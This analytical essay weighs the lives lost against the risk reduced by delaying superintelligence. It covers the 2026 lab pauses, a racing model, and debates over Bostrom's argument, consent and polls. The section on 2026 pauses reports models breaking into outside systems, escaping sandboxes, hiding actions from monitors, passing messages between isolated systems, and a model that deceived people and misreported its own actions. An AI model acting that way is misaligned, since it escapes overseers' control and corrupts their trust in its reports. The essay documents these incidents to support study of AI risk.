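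The best evidence on both the harms and the benefits of delay comes from a case where drug reviews sped up. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and reviews became much quicker. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life by getting drugs sooner. They also estimated that patients lost at most 56,000 years of life to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, and used this as the upper limit on the harm from faster reviews. By these figures, faster reviews gained at least two and a half times as many years of life as they lost.

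Some of the evidence counts against speed. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later or to need a serious new warning. The painkiller Vioxx went through a fast review in 1999 and stayed on sale for five years. An FDA scientist and his colleagues estimated that it caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

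How much delay is worthwhile also depends on the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated that for advanced pancreatic cancer the FDA should accept roughly a one-in-four chance of approving a useless drug, instead of the usual one in forty. Patients with little time left lose a great deal by waiting, as did the person with ten years to live in Bostrom's launch model.

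Drug regulators can work this way because a mistake with one drug leaves nearly all patients unharmed. They test on a few hundred people first and can withdraw a drug afterwards. They also make many separate decisions, so a policy that is right on average will save lives overall. If superintelligence is launched once for everybody, there will be no other launches to offset a mistake, and if it kills everyone, nobody will be left to withdraw it.

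### Calls to pause AI

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed. No developer announced a pause, and no government ordered one. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched the AI company xAI that July.

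The same organisation's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed in October 2025. It called for a ban that would last until certain conditions were met, rather than for a set number of months. The ban covered only superintelligence, so it would not have affected most AI work. The statement did not visibly slow anyone either. OpenAI trained its next flagship model in its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 processors, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

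Anthropic had promised to stop if it could not make its models safe enough, but it rewrote that policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, so the pledge now depends on what rivals are doing as well as on danger.

Amodei also changed his position. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* criticised an essay that Amodei had published earlier in 2026 for arguing for acceleration, and quoted the essay's closing words, "We have no time to lose." By September Amodei was asking for a slower pace, to gain an extra year or two. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed slower development within nine hours. But the endorsements don't commit the companies to a date,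 and the companies have actually stopped only a much narrower range of work.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

| | Trigger | Length | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and early signs that its Astra model was dangerously good at hacking | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release |
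| Anthropic, summer | Probably its models' breaches of three organisations during tests | Several weeks | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier training environments |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | 11 days | Training and internal use of its most capable models |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | No new date | One release, planned for October |
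| Anthropic, November | No incident | At least six weeks | The first stage of training its next model |

Reinforcement learning, the work OpenAI stopped in August, trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, often with tools that let it run programs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers used the pause to isolate these tasks from one another and from the internet. They also expanded a monitoring system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to stop the work.

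OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total cost. The monitoring alone takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, and it continues after the pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after it announced the pause.

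Before the release, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, and that Astra never tried. OpenAI credits the improvement to several long-running research efforts, so the two-week pause accounts for at most part of it. Astra could also have behaved well because it recognised the test.

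The August work seems to have been incomplete, because 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, another of its models got onto the internet. The company then stopped training and internal use of its frontier models until 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During those 11 days, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws, and they found ways to pass messages between systems that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

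This pause produced a list of flaws that engineers could fix, but it is unclear how many remain. The research groups METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier review had found further weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

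Anthropic announced its own halt on 31 August in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. The company stopped testing with outside partners and set aside its riskier training environments for several weeks, but it released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the day after the announcement.

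No agent had escaped when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was supposed to handle longer tasks with less human help. Mediafax's Romanian report *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* says that the model deceived people more often than its predecessor and did not always report accurately what it had done. It was better in other ways, such as being less inclined to avoid work. OpenAI held back a product it could have sold, which is stronger evidence of restraint than a promise. But users kept the earlier Astra, and the company had launched two other models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

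No rival announced a pause to match OpenAI's. In August the commentator Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood among leading developers to a motor race under a caution flag, though he noted that they had no formal agreement. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* described Meta as speeding up. Musk's company released Grok 4.6 that month and the Chinese developer DeepSeek released an experimental model. During OpenAI's 11-day halt in September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. Companies finish training a model well before they release it, so these launches do not prove that every rival was training at full speed.

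### Since October 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from large amounts of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that no security incident prompted the delay. That makes it the first of these pauses to come before any known failure.

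UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes how Anthropic is using the pause. Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Anthropic has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, where they are harder to steal. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei admits that they will offset some of the delay. He says he will extend the pause if security has not improved enough by January.

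Anthropic is also trying out a rule that after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on building more capable ones. If a new generation takes six months, the rule slows progress by about 8 percent. If AI systems did most of the research and a generation took only two weeks, the rule would halve the pace. However fast the research became, the wait would limit progress to 26 generations a year. The rule causes little delay now and would matter most in a runaway acceleration, provided that Anthropic followed it even when it was most tempted to break it.

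Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with the limits to be adjusted over time. Neither proposal is a delay like Anthropic's. Amodei now wants Congress to make companies assess the risks before each training run and to let a regulator block dangerous releases, because he doubts that every developer will adopt voluntary measures.

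If a pause delayed the launch of superintelligence by its full length, and a successful launch would end all deaths, a two-week pause would lead to about 2.4 million deaths and a six-week pause to about 7.3 million. By the earlier break-even figures, the two-week pause would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points to save more lives than it lost, the six-week pause by about 0.09 points, and Amodei's year or two by about 0.8 to 1.5 points. The true toll of the short pauses is probably much lower, because other work continued and a company can catch up. Their benefit is just as uncertain, since better security in a laboratory today may do little to make a superintelligence safe.

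### Why developers take more risk than they would choose together

*Racing to the precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, explains the pressure on companies with a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

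A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and that all n teams choose the same safety level. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount d loses d in the cases where it wins, which is a loss of d/n on average. In return its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Each extra win replaces a rival's success with its own, which is worth e × s. The team stops cutting when the loss and the gain are equal:

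1/n = e × s/μ, so s = μ/(n × e), or 1 if that is larger

The risk of disaster is 1 − s. It depends on the number of teams and on the ratio of μ to e:

| Number of teams | μ/e = 1 | μ/e = 2 | μ/e = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | none | none |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | none |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 60% |

With two teams, a μ of 1 and complete enmity, each team has a 25 percent chance of winning safely. If both took full precautions, each would have a 50 percent chance. Both would prefer that, but either could then improve its own odds by taking slightly fewer precautions, so neither can rely on the other without enforcement. The race becomes more dangerous with more teams, and with anything that makes it easier for a less skilled team to win by taking risks.

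The result changes if everyone can see everyone else's skill. The leader then has to be just careless enough that the team in second place would gain nothing by overtaking it. If the leader is ahead by L, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below s − L. That is worth doing if s − L is more than s × (1 − e), the value of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of

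s = L/e, or 1 if that is larger

With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, the risk is 80 percent. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity lowers it to 60 percent. Knowing about rivals can raise the risk. When μ is 1 and enmity is one half, two teams that know neither team's skill take no risk, while two that can see each other's skill run an average risk of about 42 percent, because they are often close in skill.

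Anthropic's revised policy follows the same logic by making a pause depend on having a significant lead. A report that Fudan University summarises argues that a laboratory that pauses alone falls behind without making the world safer, and that a useful pause needs leading laboratories in several countries to stop together and check on one another. In the model, a law that sets a minimum s for every team removes the gain from cutting corners and leaves the order of the teams unchanged, which may explain why companies ask for laws.

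The model underestimates the chance that companies will pause briefly. It assumes a single race in which every precaution slows a company down and the only penalty for carelessness is a disaster shared by all. In 2026 the companies also risked losing customers, and perhaps lawsuits, when their agents broke into other people's computers, and an 11-day pause was unlikely to decide who finished first. Those reasons explain why the companies paused, but they would be much weaker for a pause of a year or two, when a close rival could overtake. The events of 2026 are therefore little evidence that companies would voluntarily accept a pause that long.

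### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. One is that people call for a pause too early, nothing terrible happens, and nobody listens the next time. The 2023 letter, which called for a six-month pause, was a fair test of this. Those six months passed without a catastrophe and critics mocked the letter, yet by 2026 the heads of the largest laboratories were calling for a slower pace. The failures of that summer evidently influenced them more than the premature call in 2023.

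He also warns that work may move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries. This happened in the 1970s, though because of the American guidelines rather than the original halt. The guidelines required a laboratory of the highest security for work on the human insulin gene, so in 1978 a Harvard team took its experiment to a military research site in England, where contamination ruined it. Genentech, a new company in California, succeeded first by building the gene from chemicals, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way. The rules thus shifted the work towards a private firm and another country, but England had strict rules too, whereas an AI developer that moved to escape a ban would look for a country without them.

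A third danger, absent from the older cases, is that chip makers could keep building during a pause on training. Unused computing power would then pile up, and the first model after the pause could be far stronger than the last one before it. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run grows fourfold a year. It would be only 4 percent greater after an 11-day pause and 17 percent greater after six weeks, which hardly matters. But it would double after six months and be 16 times as great after two years. The developer could then train roughly the model it would have reached without the pause, but researchers and the public would have missed the chance to learn from the models in between. To prevent this, a long pause would need to limit chips as well as training, which would also slow many harmless uses of computing.

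Bostrom also fears that an exemption for national security would push AI into military hands, or that countries would sign an agreement and cheat. The Soviet Union cheated on the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons. While Western scientists were debating precautions, it was setting up a secret programme to make weapons with the new genetic techniques (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, 2012). The scientists' halt did not cause this, and ending it sooner would not have prevented it. The treaty failed because it had no inspections. Large AI training runs should be easier to detect than a germ laboratory, since they need enormous buildings and power supplies, but countries would have to let inspectors in.

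The pauses of 2026 have not militarised AI in any obvious way. They were too short and too voluntary to test the danger.

Whether a pause becomes permanent seems to depend on how it is meant to end. The genetic engineers who halted their own work had already planned a conference and wanted to resume. OpenAI's pauses ended when its engineers had met their own new standards. In contrast, California in 1976 barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to permanently dispose of their waste. The country still has no permanent site for the waste, so nobody has begun building a plant in California since. The condition has had the same effect as a permanent ban, without anyone having to vote for one.

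The *Statement on Superintelligence* also sets conditions but gives no way of deciding when they have been met. Bostrom thinks a pause is most likely to become permanent under a tightly enforced global ban, and least likely when a leading developer uses up its own lead by pausing, because that pause ends as soon as a competitor catches up. But that competition also makes a long pause hard to achieve.

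Even the nuclear slowdown was never complete. France drew most of its electricity from reactors by the late 1980s, China was building them in large numbers decades later, and the United States eventually started building them again. Germany closed its last three in 2023. These countries could make different choices because a reactor mostly affects the people who live near it. A superintelligence launched anywhere could affect everyone, so a country that wanted to wait would have to persuade the others to wait too.

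## Whose gains count, and what people say they want

People who agree about how risky a launch would be can still want different launch dates, because they lose different amounts by waiting. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease. A patient who may die within months has good reason to accept an operation that a healthier patient would put off until surgeons improve. Unlike patients, however, people can't each choose their own date, because superintelligence would launch for everyone at once.

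### The old, the sick and the poor

Age matters more than Bostrom's model shows, because the model gives each person a constant death rate. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries already have the death rate he expects after a successful launch, so they lose almost nothing by waiting until they begin to age.

Suppose again that the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. With death rates typical of a rich country, a 20-year-old who wanted the longest possible life would wait about 30 years, until the risk was close to 2 percent. An 80-year-old, who has roughly a 5 percent chance of dying within a year, would wait two or three years and accept a risk of nearly 40 percent.

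Poor or miserable people also have reason to prefer an early launch, since they have less to lose and more to gain. In the model, this matters only if people discount the future. Otherwise, the centuries after launch so outweigh the few years before it that the quality of those years hardly affects the launch date. The next table uses a 3 percent discount rate and the same launch risk. The 40-year row repeats Bostrom's results, and the other rows follow from his formula.

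| Years a person has left | Best wait if life after launch is as good as now | If it is twice as good | If it is ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 years | 3 months | launch now |
| 20 | 6.0 years | 3.4 years | 1.8 years |
| 40 | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 4.1 years |
| 60 | 14.8 years | 8.4 years | 5.3 years |

If life would become twice as good for a comfortable person and ten times as good for a poor one, and both have 40 years left, the best date is about two and a half years earlier for the poor person. Poor people also tend to die sooner. Bostrom notes that life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in remaining years but does not close it.

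All this assumes that poor people would share in the gains. Bostrom sets aside the question of who would profit most from a launch, but the answer affects the best launch date. Suppose a poor person with 40 years left had only a one-in-ten chance of receiving the benefits, and otherwise went on living as before. Their best wait would then be 8 years instead of 4.1, longer than the comfortable person's 6.7. A failed launch would kill the poor along with everyone else, so they have a reason to hurry only if they can expect to benefit from a successful one.

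Many of the heads of government who will decide whether to delay superintelligent AI are in their sixties or seventies, so they have a stronger selfish reason to hurry than most of the people they govern.

### Priority to the worse off

Many people hold what philosophers call the prioritarian view, that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone badly off. Bostrom argues that on this view the best wait before launching superintelligent AI is shorter, because the old, the sick and the poor are worse off and gain most from an early launch.

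The size of the effect depends on how much extra weight the worse off receive. Suppose half the population has 10 years left and half has 60, with the same launch risk as before and no discounting. If everyone's years count equally, the best wait is 4.2 years. It falls to 2.4 years if the years of people with 10 left count double, and rises to 6.8 if the years of people with 60 left count double.

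So it matters who counts as worse off, and Bostrom considers several measures. The old are worse off when measured by the number of years they have left. If the measure is total lifespan, the worst-off people in rich countries are probably those around 80, because younger people can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress and the very oldest have already lived longer than most will. Both measures favour an earlier launch, although high infant mortality makes the pattern less clear in poor countries.

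He rejects a third measure, the years a person has already lived, which would count the young as worse off. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless treated, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim.

The main opposing view is that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far past that age adds little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view, and health economists know a similar idea as the "fair innings" argument. This view would justify waiting considerably longer before launch. Suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live 36 of the 40 years that remain until 70. Even curing every cause of death would then add only four years that count, so a launch with more than a 10 percent risk of catastrophe would leave this person worse off than no launch. The corresponding limit in Bostrom's simplest calculation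 was 97 percent. A 75-year-old would have little to gain or lose unless the launch also made life much better.

Bostrom replies that people who hold this view confuse age with what usually comes with it, such as illness, loneliness and the loss of friends. If a launch restored people's health and kept their friends alive, he sees no reason why further years would lose their value at 70. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated how much the patients wanted to live.

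Surveys of the general public give his reply some support. In *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013), the Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults about treatments that would slow ageing and let people live to 120. 38 percent said they would want the treatments, and 56 percent said they would not. But in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (Donner and colleagues, 2016), about four in five of the 1,000 respondents wanted to live to at least 120 if they were guaranteed good physical and mental health. The two samples differ, so the guarantee may not explain the whole gap, but the results suggest that many people who turn down a very long life are picturing a long old age. Even so, 120 years is far short of the 1,400 in Bostrom's model.

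### The dispute over counting only existing people

Bostrom posted his paper on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many readers worry about AI. Much of the argument there was about his decision to count only people now alive, especially since he had argued from the impersonal view in 2003.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, objected that this assumption settles the answer in advance. If humanity should gamble as much as necessary to keep the present generation alive, and only AI can do that, then of course it should gamble on AI. He added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had.

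The first objection is partly right. In the earlier comparison of the two launch rules, counting only existing people accounts for most of the difference between waiting 9.4 years and waiting 38. But someone who counts only existing people may still want to launch today or in 16 years, depending on death rates and how fast safety research progresses.

The objection about earlier generations is harder to answer. Suppose people in 1900, with perhaps 30 years left on average, had been offered a 3 percent chance of living for 1,400 years and a 97 percent chance that everyone would die. Accepting would have raised their remaining life expectancy to 42 years, but it would very probably have prevented everyone now alive from existing. A strict defender of the person-affecting view can reply that people who never exist are not harmed. Anyone who still thinks the people of 1900 would have done something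 terrible by accepting must give at least some weight to later generations.

Habryka also complained that the paper often drops its own condition and makes claims about what is best overall. Bostrom's abstract supports both sides. He says there that the analysis takes a person-affecting stance, but only after an opening sentence that presents the surgery comparison as simply true.

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the paper measures even existing people's interests too narrowly, because it counts the length and quality of their lives and ignores most of what they want. People want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. This objection applies even if only living people count, because living people want humanity to continue.

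Bostrom had considered some of these wishes. Grandparents may accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may accept an earlier one for their parents' sake. He expects these effects to roughly cancel out. In reply to Kulveit, he suggested that AI might help people understand the world better. He agreed that the wish for the world not to end needed more discussion, but said it belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, one he had put off and might never write.

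To add that wish to his model, suppose each person also cares whether humanity survives the launch, even if they die before it happens. The launch risk again starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

| Value each person places on humanity's survival, in years of their own life | Best wait |
|---|---|
| none | 9.4 years |
| 40 years | 9.7 years |
| 350 years | 11.6 years |
| 1,400 years | 17 years |

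Moderate concern for humanity's future hardly changes the launch date, because people in the model already have so much to lose from a failed launch. Kulveit's objection makes a large difference only if people care about humanity's future about as much as they would about living for centuries themselves.

Bostrom generally defended his approach by saying that he was examining one moral view at a time. He does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct, and he thinks it may be one component of a more plausible, wider view. Philosophers often work this way, and his earlier papers examined the impersonal view in the same way. He also argued that governments in practice come closer to benefiting their present citizens than to benefiting all possible future people. They spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on services for people alive today, and they leave debts for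 later generations to pay.

Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out. He expects almost any politician to regard worldwide infertility as a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive could live out a happy life. This seems right, and government budgets are little evidence either way, because governments rarely have to choose between present services and the survival of humanity. Bostrom's comparison shows that people now alive get most of the weight, but he counts only them in his model.

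Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for speed and forget its assumptions. Bostrom admitted that this was plausible. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic whose newsletter is widely read in the industry, summarized the paper in *Import AI 445* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". He did mention that a pause might make sense at the very end, but his heading presents a conditional result as advice.

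### Whether anyone has agreed to the gamble

Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. In his 2025 paper *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, he argued that nobody should take such a risk with other people's lives without their informed consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a complete ban, so in his 2026 essay he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

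Kulveit thinks the surgery comparison has the same flaw, because it treats the patient's wishes as irrelevant and lets a planner choose the date. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to analyse the trade-offs first. That is a fair defence of the analysis, but it leaves open how billions of people could decide together.

Waiting also affects people who have not agreed to it, which is a difficulty for Haggstrom. Some of those who die during the wait might have chosen to risk a launch. If people must consent to a launch that could kill them, it may seem that they must equally consent to a delay that lets them die.

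One reply is that killing people is worse than failing to save them. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient does wrong even if the operation would have helped, but isn't to blame for the disease if he respects the patient's refusal. This argument applies better to a developer who decides not to launch than to a government that forbids everyone to launch, which is more like preventing willing patients from getting a treatment. The United States has allowed dying patients to try some unapproved drugs since 2018, partly because many people thought it was wrong to prevent them. But those patients risk only their own lives, whereas launching a superintelligence to help the dying would put everyone else at risk too.

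A stronger reply is that people can reconsider a delay. A majority that votes to wait this year can vote to launch next year, but nobody can reverse a fatal launch. A later vote doesn't help those who die in the meantime, so this argument supports a delay with regular reviews better than an indefinite one, to which no majority has consented.

Majority consent would also favour some groups over others. Half of the world's people are younger than about 31, and most of them can expect to live for decades. If everyone voted selfishly, the old and the sick would probably be outvoted. Children, who have the most years of life at stake, could not vote. A majority in favour of a launch would also impose the risk on everyone who voted against it. Governments often impose small risks, for example by licensing airports and power stations, but there is no accepted rule for a 5 or 20 percent risk that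 everyone dies.

Haggstrom's demand is therefore most convincing as an objection to a few companies launching at high risk on their own authority. It is less useful for choosing a launch date, because it requires asking the world's population. Nobody has a way to do that, and opinion surveys are the nearest substitute.

### How bad people think extinction would be

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied how 2,507 people in Britain and the United States think about human extinction. They asked participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people rank them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent dead, or the one between 80 percent and everyone dead.

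Far more people die in the first step than in the second, but humanity could recover only from the first. Someone who chooses the second therefore gives great weight to the loss of the future. The researchers varied the scenario to see what would change people's answers.

| Scenario | Share who thought the step to extinction was the greater |
|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills people, with no further prompt | 23% |
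| It kills zebras instead of people | 44% |
| It makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% |
| It kills people, and survival would lead to a very long and far better future | 77% |

In the comments on Bostrom's paper, one reader cited the unprompted result as evidence against Habryka's claim that people care strongly about humanity's future. The other results support the claim. Most participants seem to have focused on the immediate deaths until something drew their attention to what would follow. The answers about sterilisation fit this explanation, because twice as many people noticed the loss of the future when there were no deaths to think about.

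The 77 percent result is the most relevant to superintelligence, because people who expect superintelligence to create a far better world are picturing a future like the one in that scenario. Most participants who pictured it thought losing it would be worse than the deaths of 80 percent of humanity. High hopes for superintelligence can therefore make people more worried about extinction as well as more eager for the benefits.

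The study does not show how long people would wait to reduce the risk. Participants compared completed catastrophes, without any probabilities, and were not asked how many present deaths they would accept to make extinction less likely. Neither 23 nor 77 percent should be treated as the public's real opinion, since a short reminder doubled the lower figure.

### Polls on the pace of AI

Polls about AI itself have consistently found more support for caution than for speed.

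| Poll | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the campaign group ControlAI, January 2025 | more than 2,000 British adults | 60% would outlaw the development of AI smarter than humans |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, spring 2025 | 3,128 American adults | 80% want rules for AI safety and data security even if development is slower; 9% want the fastest development even with fewer rules |
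| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | 64% want no superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever; 5% favour fast development without regulation |
| Poll reported by Common Dreams, 2026 | American voters | 68% support the bill by Sanders and Casar |

ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute both campaign against superintelligence, so they had a reason to ask questions that would produce support for a ban. Gallup, a general polling company, found an even larger majority, but it asked about safety and data rules, which are milder than a ban. People can support such rules without wanting to delay superintelligence at all.

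The wording also groups together people who want different things. The Future of Life Institute's 64 percent includes people who would accept superintelligence once it was safe and people who never want it. The Sanders and Casar bill would prohibit superintelligence permanently, but Common Dreams described it as a pause, so some of the bill's supporters may have wanted only a delay.

People may oppose AI for reasons other than fear of extinction, such as worries about their jobs, electricity bills or faked videos. In the newsletter *AI #156 Part 2*, thezvi says that people really hate AI, but mostly for the wrong reasons. Those who oppose it because of jobs might not be reassured by a safer launch, but might change their minds if AI came with a guaranteed income.

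British and American polls also cannot show what the world's population wants. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found large differences among 25 countries. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans. The question was about everyday AI, so the answers do not show whether South Koreans would accept a dangerous launch, but the gap is a reason not to assume they share American views.

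None of the four polls on the pace of AI asked people to weigh the lives a delay might lose against the risk it might remove. Almost anyone will agree that a technology should be safe before its release if they are told of no disadvantage to waiting. Pollsters could ask a harder question by telling people that a ten-year wait might mean about 700 million deaths that an early, successful launch could have prevented, and that it might lower the chance of human extinction from 20 to 7 percent. Haggstrom guesses, perhaps rightly, that ordinary people would dismiss any such gamble with an expletive, even if the prize was living to 1,000.

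Researchers have some evidence of the risks people will take with their own lives, from the studies behind Bostrom's figure for diminishing marginal utility. But someone who would accept a 20 percent risk of their own death in return for a much longer life might refuse to impose the same risk on their children or on strangers. A survey could test this by asking respondents whether they would accept the same odds twice, once for themselves alone and once for everybody.

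Existing polls give no sign that the British or American public has consented to rapid development of superintelligence, so a company that claimed to be hurrying on the public's behalf would have little evidence for it. The polls also cannot show whether people would prefer to wait two years or twenty, because respondents have had no reason to form a view on that.

A citizens' assembly could go further. Its members are ordinary people chosen at random, who hear evidence from all sides over several weekends before they vote. Ireland used one before its 2018 referendum on abortion. An assembly on superintelligence could hear from patients who may not survive a delay as well as from researchers who fear a launch. Its members would still depend on experts to estimate the risk of a launch, and the experts disagree widely.
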